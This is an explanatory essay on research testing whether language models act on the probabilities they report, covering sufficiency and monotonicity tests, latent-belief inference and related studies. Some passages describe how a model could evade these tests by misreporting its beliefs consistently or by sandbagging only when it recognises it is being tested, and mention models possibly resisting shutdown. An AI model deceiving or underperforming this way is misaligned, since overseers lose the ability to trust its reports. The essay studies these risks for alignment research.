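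A report can also be sufficient without being calibrated. Suppose the model had reported 80% for the patients it treated and 40% for the rest. Both numbers are much too high, but the action no longer adds any information beyond the report. A model can sincerely hold a badly mistaken belief and act on it. A researcher could also correct these reports by replacing every 80% with 45% and every 40% with 15%. Such a correction wouldn't help with the model that reported 30% for everyone, because it would change every 30% to the same new number.

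Yamin and colleagues measure how badly a model fails by predicting who is ill, first from the report alone and then from the report and the action together, and comparing the average squared errors. In the example, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for treated patients and 0.15 for untreated ones reduces the error by about 11%, to 0.1875.

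### Why actions should follow the belief

Sufficiency isn't enough by itself. A model that reports random numbers and makes random decisions satisfies it, because its decisions carry no information about who is ill. If a belief explains a model's decisions, the decisions should also change when the belief does.

With two actions, the condition, called monotonicity, is that the model should not become less likely to choose treatment as its belief that a patient is ill rises. A third action, such as deferring the decision, makes the condition more complicated, because a sensible model might defer rarely when it is nearly sure either way and often when it is unsure. Its rate of deferral should then rise and later fall as the belief rises.

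Yamin and colleagues handle this by considering how much better each action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Call this difference the action's tilt. The average tilt of the agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one, should never fall as its belief rises. Only the relative sizes of the tilts matter, so the lowest can be 0 and the highest 1. In this invented example deferral has a tilt of 0.4:

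| Belief that the patient is ill | Rules out illness (tilt 0) | Defers (tilt 0.4) | Diagnoses illness (tilt 1) | Average tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0% | 15% | 85% | 0.91 |

A near-rational agent must behave like this because it chooses the best probabilities for its belief. At a belief of 20%, it can't do better by switching to the probabilities that are best at 70%, and at 70% it can't do better by switching to those that are best at 20%. When we add these two comparisons, the penalties cancel, because each set's penalty appears once on each side. An action's expected utility rises by its tilt times the rise in belief, so what remains is 0.5 times the change in average tilt, which can't be negative. The average tilt at 70% must therefore be at least as high as at 20%, and strictly higher if the agent's probabilities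 have changed.

The tilts depend on the model's preferences, which the researchers don't know, so a computer has to search for them. The researchers first sort the reports from low to high, divide them into groups, and record how often the model took each action in each group. The computer then looks for tilts that make the average rise whenever the mix of actions changes. If it finds some, the data satisfy the strict form of the condition. If it finds only tilts for which the average never falls but sometimes stays flat, the data satisfy only the weak form. If the average falls somewhere under every choice of tilts, no near-rational agent with the reported beliefs could have acted as the model did.

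### What the two conditions establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that the data fit a near-rational agent that believes its own reports exactly when sufficiency and monotonicity both hold. Here the agent may sometimes be indifferent between several sets of probabilities, so the penalty need only be convex. The derivations above show that such an agent must satisfy both conditions. For the converse, they construct an agent that believes whatever the model reported and takes each action as often as the model did after that report. Monotonicity guarantees that some penalty makes those frequencies the agent's best choice. Economists know this step well, and *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves a closely related equivalence. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions have the same relation to the truth as the model's.

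The invented agent and the model then produce exactly the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes, so no test that uses only these three things could distinguish them.

### What happened when models took the test

The experiment used four diagnosis tasks. One drew on heart records from Columbia University Medical Center and another on an American health survey that covers diabetes. A paediatrics expert built the other two as networks of probabilities, one for children with suspected fever and one for crying babies who might have colic. The model might read about a man between 50 and 69, in hospital, with a particular abnormality on his heart tracing, and give the probability that he has structural heart disease. It read the same description in a separate conversation, so that its earlier answer couldn't influence it, and chose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The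 prompt didn't mention the consequences of a mistake.

The researchers tested four model configurations from 2025: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. They ran each configuration on 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times. All 16 pairings of configuration and task failed strict sufficiency. Adding the action improved the prediction of who was ill by an average of about 15% for Llama and about 5 to 6% for the other three.

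With enough data, a researcher can detect even a trivial departure from sufficiency, so the size of the improvement matters more than the fact that all 16 failed. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, and Wilder, a coauthor, thinks it is useful to say that models have beliefs in tasks like these. But an improvement of 5% isn't negligible. In the example with 200 patients, it would mean that about 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated were ill, even though the model reported the same probability for both groups. Real reports vary from patient to patient, so this comparison is rough.

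Miscalibration doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers corrected the reports to match how often patients were really ill, without changing their order, all 16 pairings still failed. In 15 of them, the estimated information left in the action rose. This may be because the correction often gives neighbouring reports the same value, which discards information.

Preferences about particular patients are harder to exclude. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Yamin and colleagues predicted the model's action and measured how much knowing whether the patient was really ill improved the prediction. This knowledge usually helped less when the predictor also had the patient's description, as it would if the model cared about something like age. It still helped significantly in 12 of 16 pairings, which they took as a sign of inconsistency that context can't explain. That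 inference seems doubtful because the model saw only the description, so a predictor that used the description perfectly would have gained nothing from knowing whether the patient was ill. The remaining gain probably reflects the predictor's limits.

Some of the failure may also come from noise in the reports. When the researchers repeated a question, a model's answers typically varied by about ten percentage points. If its decisions follow a steadier belief, they will contain information that a single report misses. Smolin and Wilder reran the sufficiency test with a degree of belief inferred from many answers instead of one report, and found average violations below 5% for highly capable models. They used different tasks and a different measure, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that a model's belief can be more orderly than a single reply indicates.

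The models did better on monotonicity. Nine pairings satisfied the strict form, six satisfied only the weak form, and one satisfied neither. The February version compared two actions at a time, which helps show where the violations occurred. Llama on the diabetes task was the only pairing in which the choice between diagnosing and ruling out ever moved significantly in the wrong direction. All the other violations involved deferral. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations.

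The reports were usually consistent with the decisions, even though they left out some of what the models knew. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found a similar pattern when models stated their confidence in their own answers. Stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that it is closer to a readout of the model's readiness to commit than to an estimate of its accuracy.

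The wording of the question can also affect the reported probability. When the researchers told models that the probabilities would be scored by squared error, GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the question was repeated. Llama's changed by about 22 points, roughly twice as much as on repetition. Researchers can use the sufficiency test to choose between wordings. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compared probabilities from prompts that stated the costs of errors with probabilities from prompts that didn't, and chose the plain question based on the results.

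### Acting on a different belief, or acting badly

A model can act against the probability it reports because it has a different belief from the one it stated, or because it is bad at working out which action a belief calls for. Experimenters can separate these explanations by telling the model how bad each mistake would be. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using invented cases for which they knew the correct probability. Suppose the mistakes are equally bad, so the model should act if the probability is above 50%. The correct probability is 60%, and the model reports 40% but acts. It has made the right choice even though its report called for the wrong one, and Sun and colleagues note that it may have used a different belief to decide.

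In another test, GPT-5.5 was given the probabilities and only had to choose an action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the right one, so any mismatch between its own reported probabilities and its actions probably came from using different beliefs in the two prompts. With no reasoning, it chose the right action only 87 to 90% of the time, so some of its mismatches may have been errors in choosing an action.

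Smaller models are less consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters on choices between two actions with stated costs. The models often acted against the probability they had given in the same reply, and they changed their probabilities when the costs appeared, although the evidence was the same.

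### Consistent probabilities are a separate matter

A model can act on its reported probabilities even if they contradict one another. Suppose it reports that a crying baby has a 50% chance of colic if the abdomen is swollen, a 20% chance if it isn't, and a one-in-three chance of having a swollen abdomen. Before anyone examines the baby, the model should put the chance of colic at 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 30%. If it reports 45%, it has broken a rule of probability. But it may still make the same decisions as an agent that believed the chance was 45%, and pass both tests above.

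Yamin, Tang and colleagues also checked this rule. The models usually broke it by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and no model, including GPT-5 with high reasoning, was consistently the best. So models that were good at acting on their stated probabilities weren't necessarily good at keeping them consistent.

### What passing cannot rule out

A model that passes both tests has behaved as if it believed its reports, but Yamin and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it believes. It considers a missed illness and a needless treatment equally bad, so it treats whenever its belief is above 50%, and therefore whenever its report is above 25%. A report of 30% always stands for a belief of 60%, so the action reveals nothing about the belief that the report doesn't, and higher reports lead to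 more treatment. The model therefore passes both tests. An observer who took its reports at face value would conclude that it considers a missed illness three times as bad as a needless treatment, and would be wrong about both its belief and its desire.

We could tell from the outcomes that the reports were too low. But a model that sincerely underestimated every risk, and did consider missed illnesses three times as bad, would produce the same reports, decisions and outcomes. By the theorem, no analysis of the reports, decisions and outcomes could distinguish a model that lies about the risks from one that sincerely underestimates them.

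The test can catch a model that leaves information out of its reports but still uses it in its decisions, like the one that reported 30% for all 200 patients. Such a model can avoid being caught by distorting its reports consistently, as the model that halves its beliefs does, or by no longer using the information in its decisions. For example, to appear less skilled, a model could ignore half of a patient's symptoms and base both its report and its decision on the rest. This would make its decisions worse, but if it recognised that it was being tested, it could do this only during the test.

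## Predicting a model's decisions from one inferred degree of belief

A model's reported probability can change by ten percentage points when someone repeats the question, so any single report is an imprecise measure of whatever guides its decisions. Smolin and Wilder's study, published in September 2026, addresses this by asking each model many questions about the same unknown fact. They infer the degree of belief that best explains some of the answers, then check whether it predicts the others. The inferred number is a latent belief because it can't be read directly from anything the model writes.

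A degree of belief inferred from some of a model's behavior can fail to predict its other decisions. Suppose a model recommends screening a patient for kidney disease and says that the disease is very likely, but turns down a generous bet that the patient has it. An observer who inferred a high degree of belief from the recommendation and the report would wrongly predict that the model takes the bet. A dislike of betting might explain one such mismatch, but the same rule connecting belief to bets has to hold for hundreds of patients.

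### Sixteen questions about each unknown fact

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile described a 70-year-old man of healthy weight who did not have diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease.

Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill somebody each night, and by day the survivors argue about whom to vote out. The model read everything one player could see partway through a recorded game and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In one example, it saw the game as Alex, an innocent player, and had to assess Jamie, who hadn't spoken yet. Two of Alex's six surviving companions were werewolves, so a sensible starting estimate of the chance that Jamie was a werewolf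 is one in three.

In the remaining cases, the model forecast the results of social science experiments. In one experiment, some participants read an article about rising share prices while others read one about Verizon's phone network. All then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year. The model had to judge whether those who read the share price article would give higher ratings on average.

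For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions. These are the versions for kidney disease:

| Kind of question | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 | Give a probability, pick one of five probability ranges, or pick a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Open decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least, say, 10% |
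| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins, say, 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |
| Cost of errors | 4 | Decide on screening when missing a case is, say, 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The last three kinds of question are different framings of the same problem. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1). Screening is worthwhile above the same threshold if a missed case is *r* times as bad as a needless test. Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of about 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

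Suppose a model believes to degree 0.15 that a patient has the disease. At *r* = 9, accepting the bet has an expected gain of 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.50 points, so the model should accept. At *r* = 4, the expected gain is 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 = −0.25 points, so the model should decline. The model should also screen the patient if the threshold is 10% but not if it is 20%. If an agent follows the instructions and cares only about points, its degree of belief determines all 12 decisions.

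The reverse isn't true, because every threshold is at or below one third. An agent with a 40% degree of belief would make the same 12 decisions as one with a 90% degree of belief. These questions can therefore show whether a model distinguishes a small risk from a moderate one, but they provide little evidence about whether it distinguishes a moderate risk from near certainty.

### From a belief to a decision

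Real models don't switch from declining to accepting at an exact point, so Smolin and Wilder describe each yes-or-no decision with a formula that gives a chance of acting:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the latent belief, and *a* = 1 means the model takes the action that is better if the unknown is true, such as accepting the bet. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is 0 when *p* is 50%, negative below that and positive above. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case.

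Together α and β determine the threshold *T*, the degree of belief at which the model is as likely to act as not. At that point logit(*T*) = −α/β. The formula can then take a simpler form:

odds of acting = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *T*)^β

The 9-to-1 bet has a threshold of 10%. If the model's belief is 0.15 and β = 2, the odds of *z* are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, and the odds of *T* are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111. Their ratio is 1.59, which is squared because β = 2. This gives odds of 2.52 to 1, so the model accepts about 72% of the time. On the 4-to-1 bet, which has a threshold of 20%, the same model accepts about 33% of the time. A larger β makes the switch sharper. At β = 10, the model accepts the 9-to-1 bet about 99% of the time and the 4-to-1 bet about 3% of the time.

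Smolin and Wilder allow only positive values of β, which builds the monotonicity condition of Yamin and colleagues into the formula. A negative β would describe a model that screened patients less often the more it suspected disease. Someone who only wanted accurate predictions would allow negative values too, because the formula could then predict such a model very well. With only positive values, the formula can predict a model only if it behaves in a way that makes sense for a believer.

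The formula leaves the scale of *z* open, since someone could stretch or squeeze every value and adjust the other numbers to compensate. The model's reported probability fixes the scale. Smolin and Wilder assume that the report follows the distribution

Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

which is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with its average at *z*. The number φ measures how tightly reports cluster around that average. If *z* is 0.15 and φ is 50, reports typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 15%; if φ is 10, they typically fall within about 11. A model can thus report 12% one time and 20% the next while its latent belief stays at 15%. Similar formulas cover the five probability ranges and the five phrases.

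These formulas do not require the model to follow the thresholds in its instructions. If a prompt gives a screening threshold of 10% but the model behaves as if it were 25%, the fitted value of *T* will be about 25%.

### Working back to the belief

Smolin and Wilder first use about 64% of the cases to learn how a particular model answers each question. They find the values of α, β and φ, and the spread of beliefs across cases, that make the model's answers most probable. They use another 16% of the cases to decide when to stop adjusting these values. For each case in the remaining 20%, about 100 per domain, they infer a belief from some of the model's answers about it.

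To simplify that inference, suppose a model accepts the 9-to-1 bet on a patient and declines the 4-to-1 bet, with β = 2 and thresholds of 10% and 20%. Its belief might be 5%, 15% or 50%, and the observer initially considers these equally likely.

| Possible belief | Chance of accepting at 9 to 1 | Chance of declining at 4 to 1 | Chance of both | Revised probability of this belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
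| 5% | 18% | 96% | 18% | 25% |
| 15% | 72% | 67% | 48% | 67% |
| 50% | 99% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

Each value in the last column is the chance in the previous column divided by that column's total. The average belief, weighted by these revised probabilities, is 0.25 × 5% + 0.67 × 15% + 0.08 × 50%, or about 15%, so the observer predicts that the model will report roughly that probability. The actual procedure works the same way but uses many more answers and a continuous range of beliefs.

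Smolin and Wilder used the 13 decisions to predict the three reports, and vice versa. They inferred the belief for each case without using the answers they were predicting.

### How well the predictions worked

They tested nine models from several companies. The smallest was Google's Gemma 3 4B, and the most capable was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The others were two larger Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

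One measure of success is concordance, the share of pairs of patients the prediction ranks correctly, among pairs the model treated differently. For example, if the model chose to screen one patient but not the other, the ranking is correct if the prediction gave the first patient a higher chance of being screened. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5. For capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95.

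Concordance measures only whether the predictions put cases in the right order. Smolin and Wilder also calculated R², which compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from always guessing the average answer to each question. An R² of 60% means the squared errors are 40% as large. Capable models had values of 60 to 90%, while both measures were much lower for weak models. Even predictions based on a correct account of a model's beliefs wouldn't reach 100%, because the random choice of words makes some answers unpredictable.

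Weak models also gave more answers that a program couldn't read. Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which even one of the 16 answers was unreadable. They kept at least 94% of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and GLM-5 cases in every domain, but only 63% of Llama's Werewolf cases. Llama may have been particularly erratic on the dropped cases, which would mean its score overstates how well it performed.

A single number might predict a model's answers fairly well and still leave out something important. To check, Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number for every case and let it influence the decisions in either direction. This barely changed the predictions for any of the nine models in any of the three domains. Replacing the smooth formula with a more flexible curve, which could rise at different rates at different levels of belief, did not improve the predictions either.

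The second number didn't help, which limits the preferences the models could have had. A general reluctance to screen wouldn't require a second number, because α already captures any tendency that is the same for every patient. But predicting the doctor who acts at a lower probability of illness when the patient is young would take two numbers per patient, one for the risk and one for the value of an early diagnosis. If the models had preferences of this kind, they were too weak to matter or rose and fell with the risk.

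The latent beliefs of highly capable models also came close to satisfying the sufficiency condition. But Smolin and Wilder's version of that check is slightly too easy to pass, because they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision whose leftover information they were measuring. The effect is probably modest, since that decision was only one of the 16 answers.

### Predicting decisions in unfamiliar settings

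An observer who has seen a model take hundreds of bets could learn to predict its bets without any notion of belief. Predicting them is harder for an observer who has seen only how the model handles thresholds and costs. This second observer has to assume that something stays constant when the wording changes, and a degree of belief is the obvious candidate.

Smolin and Wilder fitted their formulas on all but one of the framings and then predicted the decisions in the one left out. They did the same with whole domains. For example, an observer might learn how a model's belief about kidney disease governs its choices and then have to predict its votes in Werewolf. Capable models remained predictable in both tests, and the more capable the model, the less the observer needed to know about the particular setting. The results were similar when the observer inferred the belief from the three reports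 alone, except that R² was lower for decisions in Werewolf when the formulas came from the other domains.

This is the best evidence in the study that the latent belief is more than a convenient summary of one set of answers. It also matters for alignment, because a safety tester can't try every situation in advance. However, the framings and domains are similar in that every question concerns a clearly stated unknown with two possible answers, and most state the stakes in numbers. A model that has learned to solve textbook decision problems could use the same method for both kidney disease and Werewolf.

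### What a single report captures

Asking 16 questions about everything a model might believe would take many queries, so Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all the other answers with predictions based only on the numerical probability. For the best models, the probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

The percentage is the reported probability's improvement over guessing, divided by the improvement from using all the other answers. For example, suppose all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the reported probability alone gives 0.87. Guessing gives 0.50, so the report recovers 0.37 of the 0.40 improvement, or about 93%. Weak models' reports recovered noticeably less, particularly when the measure was R² and the task was to forecast experiments.

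This makes a capable model's reported probability a better guide than its earlier failures might suggest. But in the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, every model's decisions contained some information that was missing from its reports. The two findings are consistent if a good report contains most of the information that guides a model's choices, but is slightly imprecise.

### Whether models use the thresholds they are given

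The probability a model reports can be wrong and still predict which patients the model will screen. For example, if a model said 30% whenever it was about to screen and 20% whenever it wasn't, its reports would predict its decisions, but it might be ignoring an instruction to screen everyone above 10%. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the threshold in each prompt with the threshold the model appeared to use. They show results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra.

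Terra came closest to following the instructions, and the framing made little difference to it. The weaker models' thresholds were further from the instructed ones and depended on the framing. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when the prompt stated a threshold or a cost ratio. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a risk-averse agent would also be more cautious when the prompt describes a bet.

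They conclude that weaker models can still have degrees of belief, because their choices vary together, but that these beliefs may not take the form of probabilities. Similarly, a person who feels "fairly worried" about a patient may make several consistent decisions based on that feeling without ever comparing a percentage with a threshold.

Comparing the fitted thresholds with those stated in the prompt also helps to catch a model that always reports half of what it believes. If the prompt says to act at 10%, a model that obeyed while halving its reports would act whenever its report exceeded about 5%, so its fitted threshold would be about half the stated one. Because the prompt sets the threshold, an observer can't so easily attribute the mismatch to unusual preferences. Terra's fitted thresholds don't show this pattern. A model could still escape detection by distorting its decisions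 to match its reports, but some of its decisions would then be worse.

### Would a risk calculator pass?

A program could compute a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history. It would print the risk when asked for a probability, and decide whether to take a bet by comparing the risk with 1/(*r* + 1). An observer could predict its answers perfectly from one number, the risk, but few people would say the program believes anything about the patient.

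Smolin and Wilder partly answer this objection by assessing beliefs purely by their predictive value. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For their purposes, a consistent risk score that guides many decisions can serve as a belief. The models also do more than the calculator. Lederman and Mahowald favour hypotheses that cover a wide range of circumstances, and one that covers medicine, a party game and survey research has at least a wider range than a formula for kidney disease.

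It is harder to say how much of the success comes from the model and how much from the cases. Any competent system would give an elderly patient with diabetes and heart disease a higher probability than a healthy 25-year-old, and would be more willing to screen the older patient. The model's reports and decisions would then predict each other well even if it produced them separately, because both would depend on the same obvious facts about the patient.

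To rule this out, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same and see whether the answers still move together. Smolin and Wilder did something close to this in a separate experiment on branching reasoning. Reports and decisions that followed the same stretch of reasoning generally predicted each other better than ones that followed different reasoning about the same case. This supports the idea that reports and decisions share a source beyond the evidence itself, but the experiment covered only two of the nine models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

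Predictable choices don't require a belief about anything unknown. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to them. A simple formula that weighted each quality predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems. Because the problems stated every rating, the formula needed only the models' priorities, not a degree of belief.

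The models also had to name the quality that mattered most to each choice. Their answers matched the one that mattered most according to the formula only about 61% of the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which Freedman and Toni treat as a reconstruction of the models' priorities and not as the truth about them. The models weren't answering at random, because when one of the four qualities was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, they almost never named it. Still, a model may report the reasons for its choices inaccurately even when an observer can predict those choices. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models do rather better when asked how likely something is.

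### Beliefs that nobody asks about

All 16 prompts name the unknown and tell the model to reason before it answers. A model could therefore work out a new estimate each time, and the estimates would agree because the evidence was the same. That may be enough for an interpretationist, since a person who is asked about the capital of France also has to bring the answer to mind. But it leaves open whether the estimate would have any effect if the prompt didn't call for it.

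Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised evidence of real computer systems when investigators asked about it, but rarely did while working. A tester who had relied on direct questions would have badly mispredicted its behaviour.

The open decision is the closest to ordinary use because it mentions neither a probability nor a payoff. But it still prompts the model to think about kidney disease, since the decision is whether to screen for it. A harder test would not mention the disease. For example, ibuprofen can harm people with weak kidneys, so a model that suspects kidney disease should be reluctant to recommend it for a sore back. If the latent belief predicted the choice of painkiller as well as it predicts the bets, this would be much better evidence that the belief influences the model's decisions even when the prompt doesn't raise the disease.

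### Tasks with many steps

Each task in the study ends after a single decision. Smolin and Wilder call this an important limitation and want future work to go beyond it. Wilder had also written on his blog that the approach still needed to be tested in harder settings that would put models under more stress.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what might go wrong. In its experiment, a small model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a grid drawn in text, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step, so it never lacked the information it needed. In three failures described in detail, it moved into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly said the wall was there.

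They also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, by interrupting it and forcing a choice. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of the model's reports about the grid changed on only 14 of those occasions. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six of the model's reports about its surroundings stayed correct, so a new mistake about where the walls were doesn't seem to have caused those changes.

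This is a problem for predicting every action from a model's beliefs about its surroundings. But a good move in a maze also depends on planning, and a model may know where the walls are without working out which route leads to the key. Adding the reports to a record of the model's behaviour did improve forecasts of when it was about to abandon a good move. Okcu and colleagues also tried to infer the model's preferences from its moves, but the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of its later choices among four directions. Because the model's aims are so uncertain, it is hard to tell whether it failed to act on a belief or the researchers failed to identify its aim.

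Belief may describe a model best when the model is answering a short, well-posed question. The model then has all the evidence in front of it, has few options, and is usually told what follows from each degree of belief. An agent that spends a day writing software has to decide what its evidence is, remember it, and notice when it matters. Smolin and Wilder's scores don't measure how often an inferred belief would still predict the agent's decisions under those conditions.

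### Models with nothing to hide

None of the questions gave a model a reason to mislead anyone, not even those about Werewolf, a game that depends on lying. The models read other players' lies as analysts, and were warned in the prompt that they weren't necessarily being asked for the next move. They never had to play a werewolf who knew the truth and wanted the village to believe something else.

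Detecting lies is one of the main uses alignment researchers have for beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder say that their results provide foundations for tests such as MASK. The results support the assumption that capable models have something stable to compare a lie with, but they don't show that the latent belief would still predict a model's actions if the model had a motive to hide it. Researchers could test this by giving the model the role of a werewolf, inferring its belief from private bets, and checking whether the same belief explains both its public statements and its votes.

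The topics also had little to do with the models' own circumstances. A safety tester might want to know whether a model believes that it is being tested, that a monitor is watching, or that its developers plan to retrain it. Models may be less consistent about these things than about kidney disease. As Smith and colleagues pointed out, a prompt can easily change what a model takes its own situation to be, whereas asking about a patient's kidneys is unlikely to change the patient's medical history. Another possible reason is that developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

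Models' answers about themselves can follow a clear pattern that reflects something other than what the questions appear to measure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects such as personality, empathy and coping with emotion. A single hidden dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. It seemed to reflect partly how readily a model attributed feelings and bodily sensations to itself, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. It didn't correspond to any of the traits the questionnaires were supposed to measure.

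A researcher who had used only the empathy questionnaire might have mistaken this dimension for empathy. Smolin and Wilder are better protected against such a mistake because they tie their hidden number to a reported probability and test it against decisions with known payoffs. A questionnaire has no equivalent of the 9-to-1 bet. But if they asked a model how likely it was that someone was monitoring it, the answer might reflect a trained way of talking about monitoring. They would then need to check the answer against decisions that the model didn't recognise as part of the same interview.

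### The missing frontier models

The two strongest models in the study were not the strongest of their generation. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) described Sol as the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave Sol 59 points, Terra 55 and Luna 51 on a general index of capability. By mid-November newer models had overtaken all three. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and neither was among the study's nine models.

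Smolin and Wilder found that latent beliefs generally predicted more of a model's behaviour as capability rose, which suggests that they would predict the behaviour of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at least as well as Terra's. This is probably true for kidney disease and bets, though concordance there is already near 0.95, which leaves little room for improvement.

However, high scores from stronger models would be harder to interpret. A weak model that answers 16 differently worded questions consistently probably isn't doing so on purpose, but a strong model might recognise that the questions belong together and work out which answers a consistent agent would give. This would hardly matter for kidney disease, since a model that is deliberately consistent about a patient is still predictable. It would matter a great deal for questions about whether the model would resist being shut down.

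## Where models' stated beliefs, updates and actions disagree

When Smolin and Wilder offered capable models bets on kidney disease, the models' bets mostly matched the probabilities they reported. Other researchers have found models betting against their own forecasts, revising probabilities by the wrong amount, and changing a secret choice partway through a game. Someone who knew what such a model believed at one moment could easily mispredict what it did next.

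### Betting against a forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, had models forecast events and then bet on them. The revised version, renamed *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, covers seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

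The first bets were on a fair coin. Each model had $100 to bet in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models always placed the best possible bet, and only Gemma ever chose the wrong side. Most of the models could therefore work out a good bet when the probability was obvious.

The main test used questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues measured each forecast in two ways. They asked the model to state a probability, and they also asked it to answer T or F and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They then showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

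A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market's price is 40%, because it can pay 40 cents for a contract it values at 70. Each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. In one version of the task, the models had to maximise the logarithm of their money, which rewards caution. Most models' bets were, on average, further from the ideal than not betting.

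Perhaps the models learned something from the price. It reflects what other forecasters think, so a sensible model might move its own forecast towards it. Suppose the model gives weight *w* to the market's probability *m* and the remaining weight to its original forecast *p*. Its new belief *q* is then *wm* + (1 − *w*)*p*, and so

*q* − *m* = (1 − *w*)(*p* − *m*)

As long as *w* is less than 1, *q* is on the same side of the price as *p* was. If the model moves two thirds of the way from 70% to the market's 40%, to 50%, a bettor maximising the logarithm of its money should cut its stake from $50 to about $17 but still bet that the event will happen. It should bet the other way only if its probability falls below 40%.

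The models' choices of side in the two versions of the task had a correlation of about 0.9, so they probably weren't choosing at random, as a model might if it deferred to the market completely and had no reason to prefer either side. Noisy forecasts can't be the whole explanation either, because fewer than half of the GPT models' bets matched, and noise would bring that share closer to half but not below it.

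A simpler mistake might explain some of the results: a model might bet on whatever it expects to happen, regardless of the price. Suppose it forecasts a 70% chance of an event, and a contract on the event is priced at 90%. The contract is overpriced, so the model should bet against the event even though it is likely. A model making this mistake would bet on the event, and Pal and colleagues would count the bet as inconsistent. The coin test couldn't reveal the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely than the other. The model would be using its forecast but misunderstanding what makes a bet good.

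### Acting on low confidence

In another of Pal and colleagues' tests, the models answered trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592. They could answer directly or, if unsure, use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. Models might reasonably start searching at different levels of confidence, so the researchers tested only for monotonicity, meaning whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower. Most models did, but the relationship was only moderate. There was almost no relationship for Mistral's stated confidence or for Llama's confidence as measured from its network.

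The researchers also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they would back down more often when they had been less confident. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, while the Gemini models did no better than the small models. Across all these tests, a model's calibration correlated only weakly with its consistency, at 0.17 on average. So a developer who has checked that a model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time still doesn't know whether the model will act on them.

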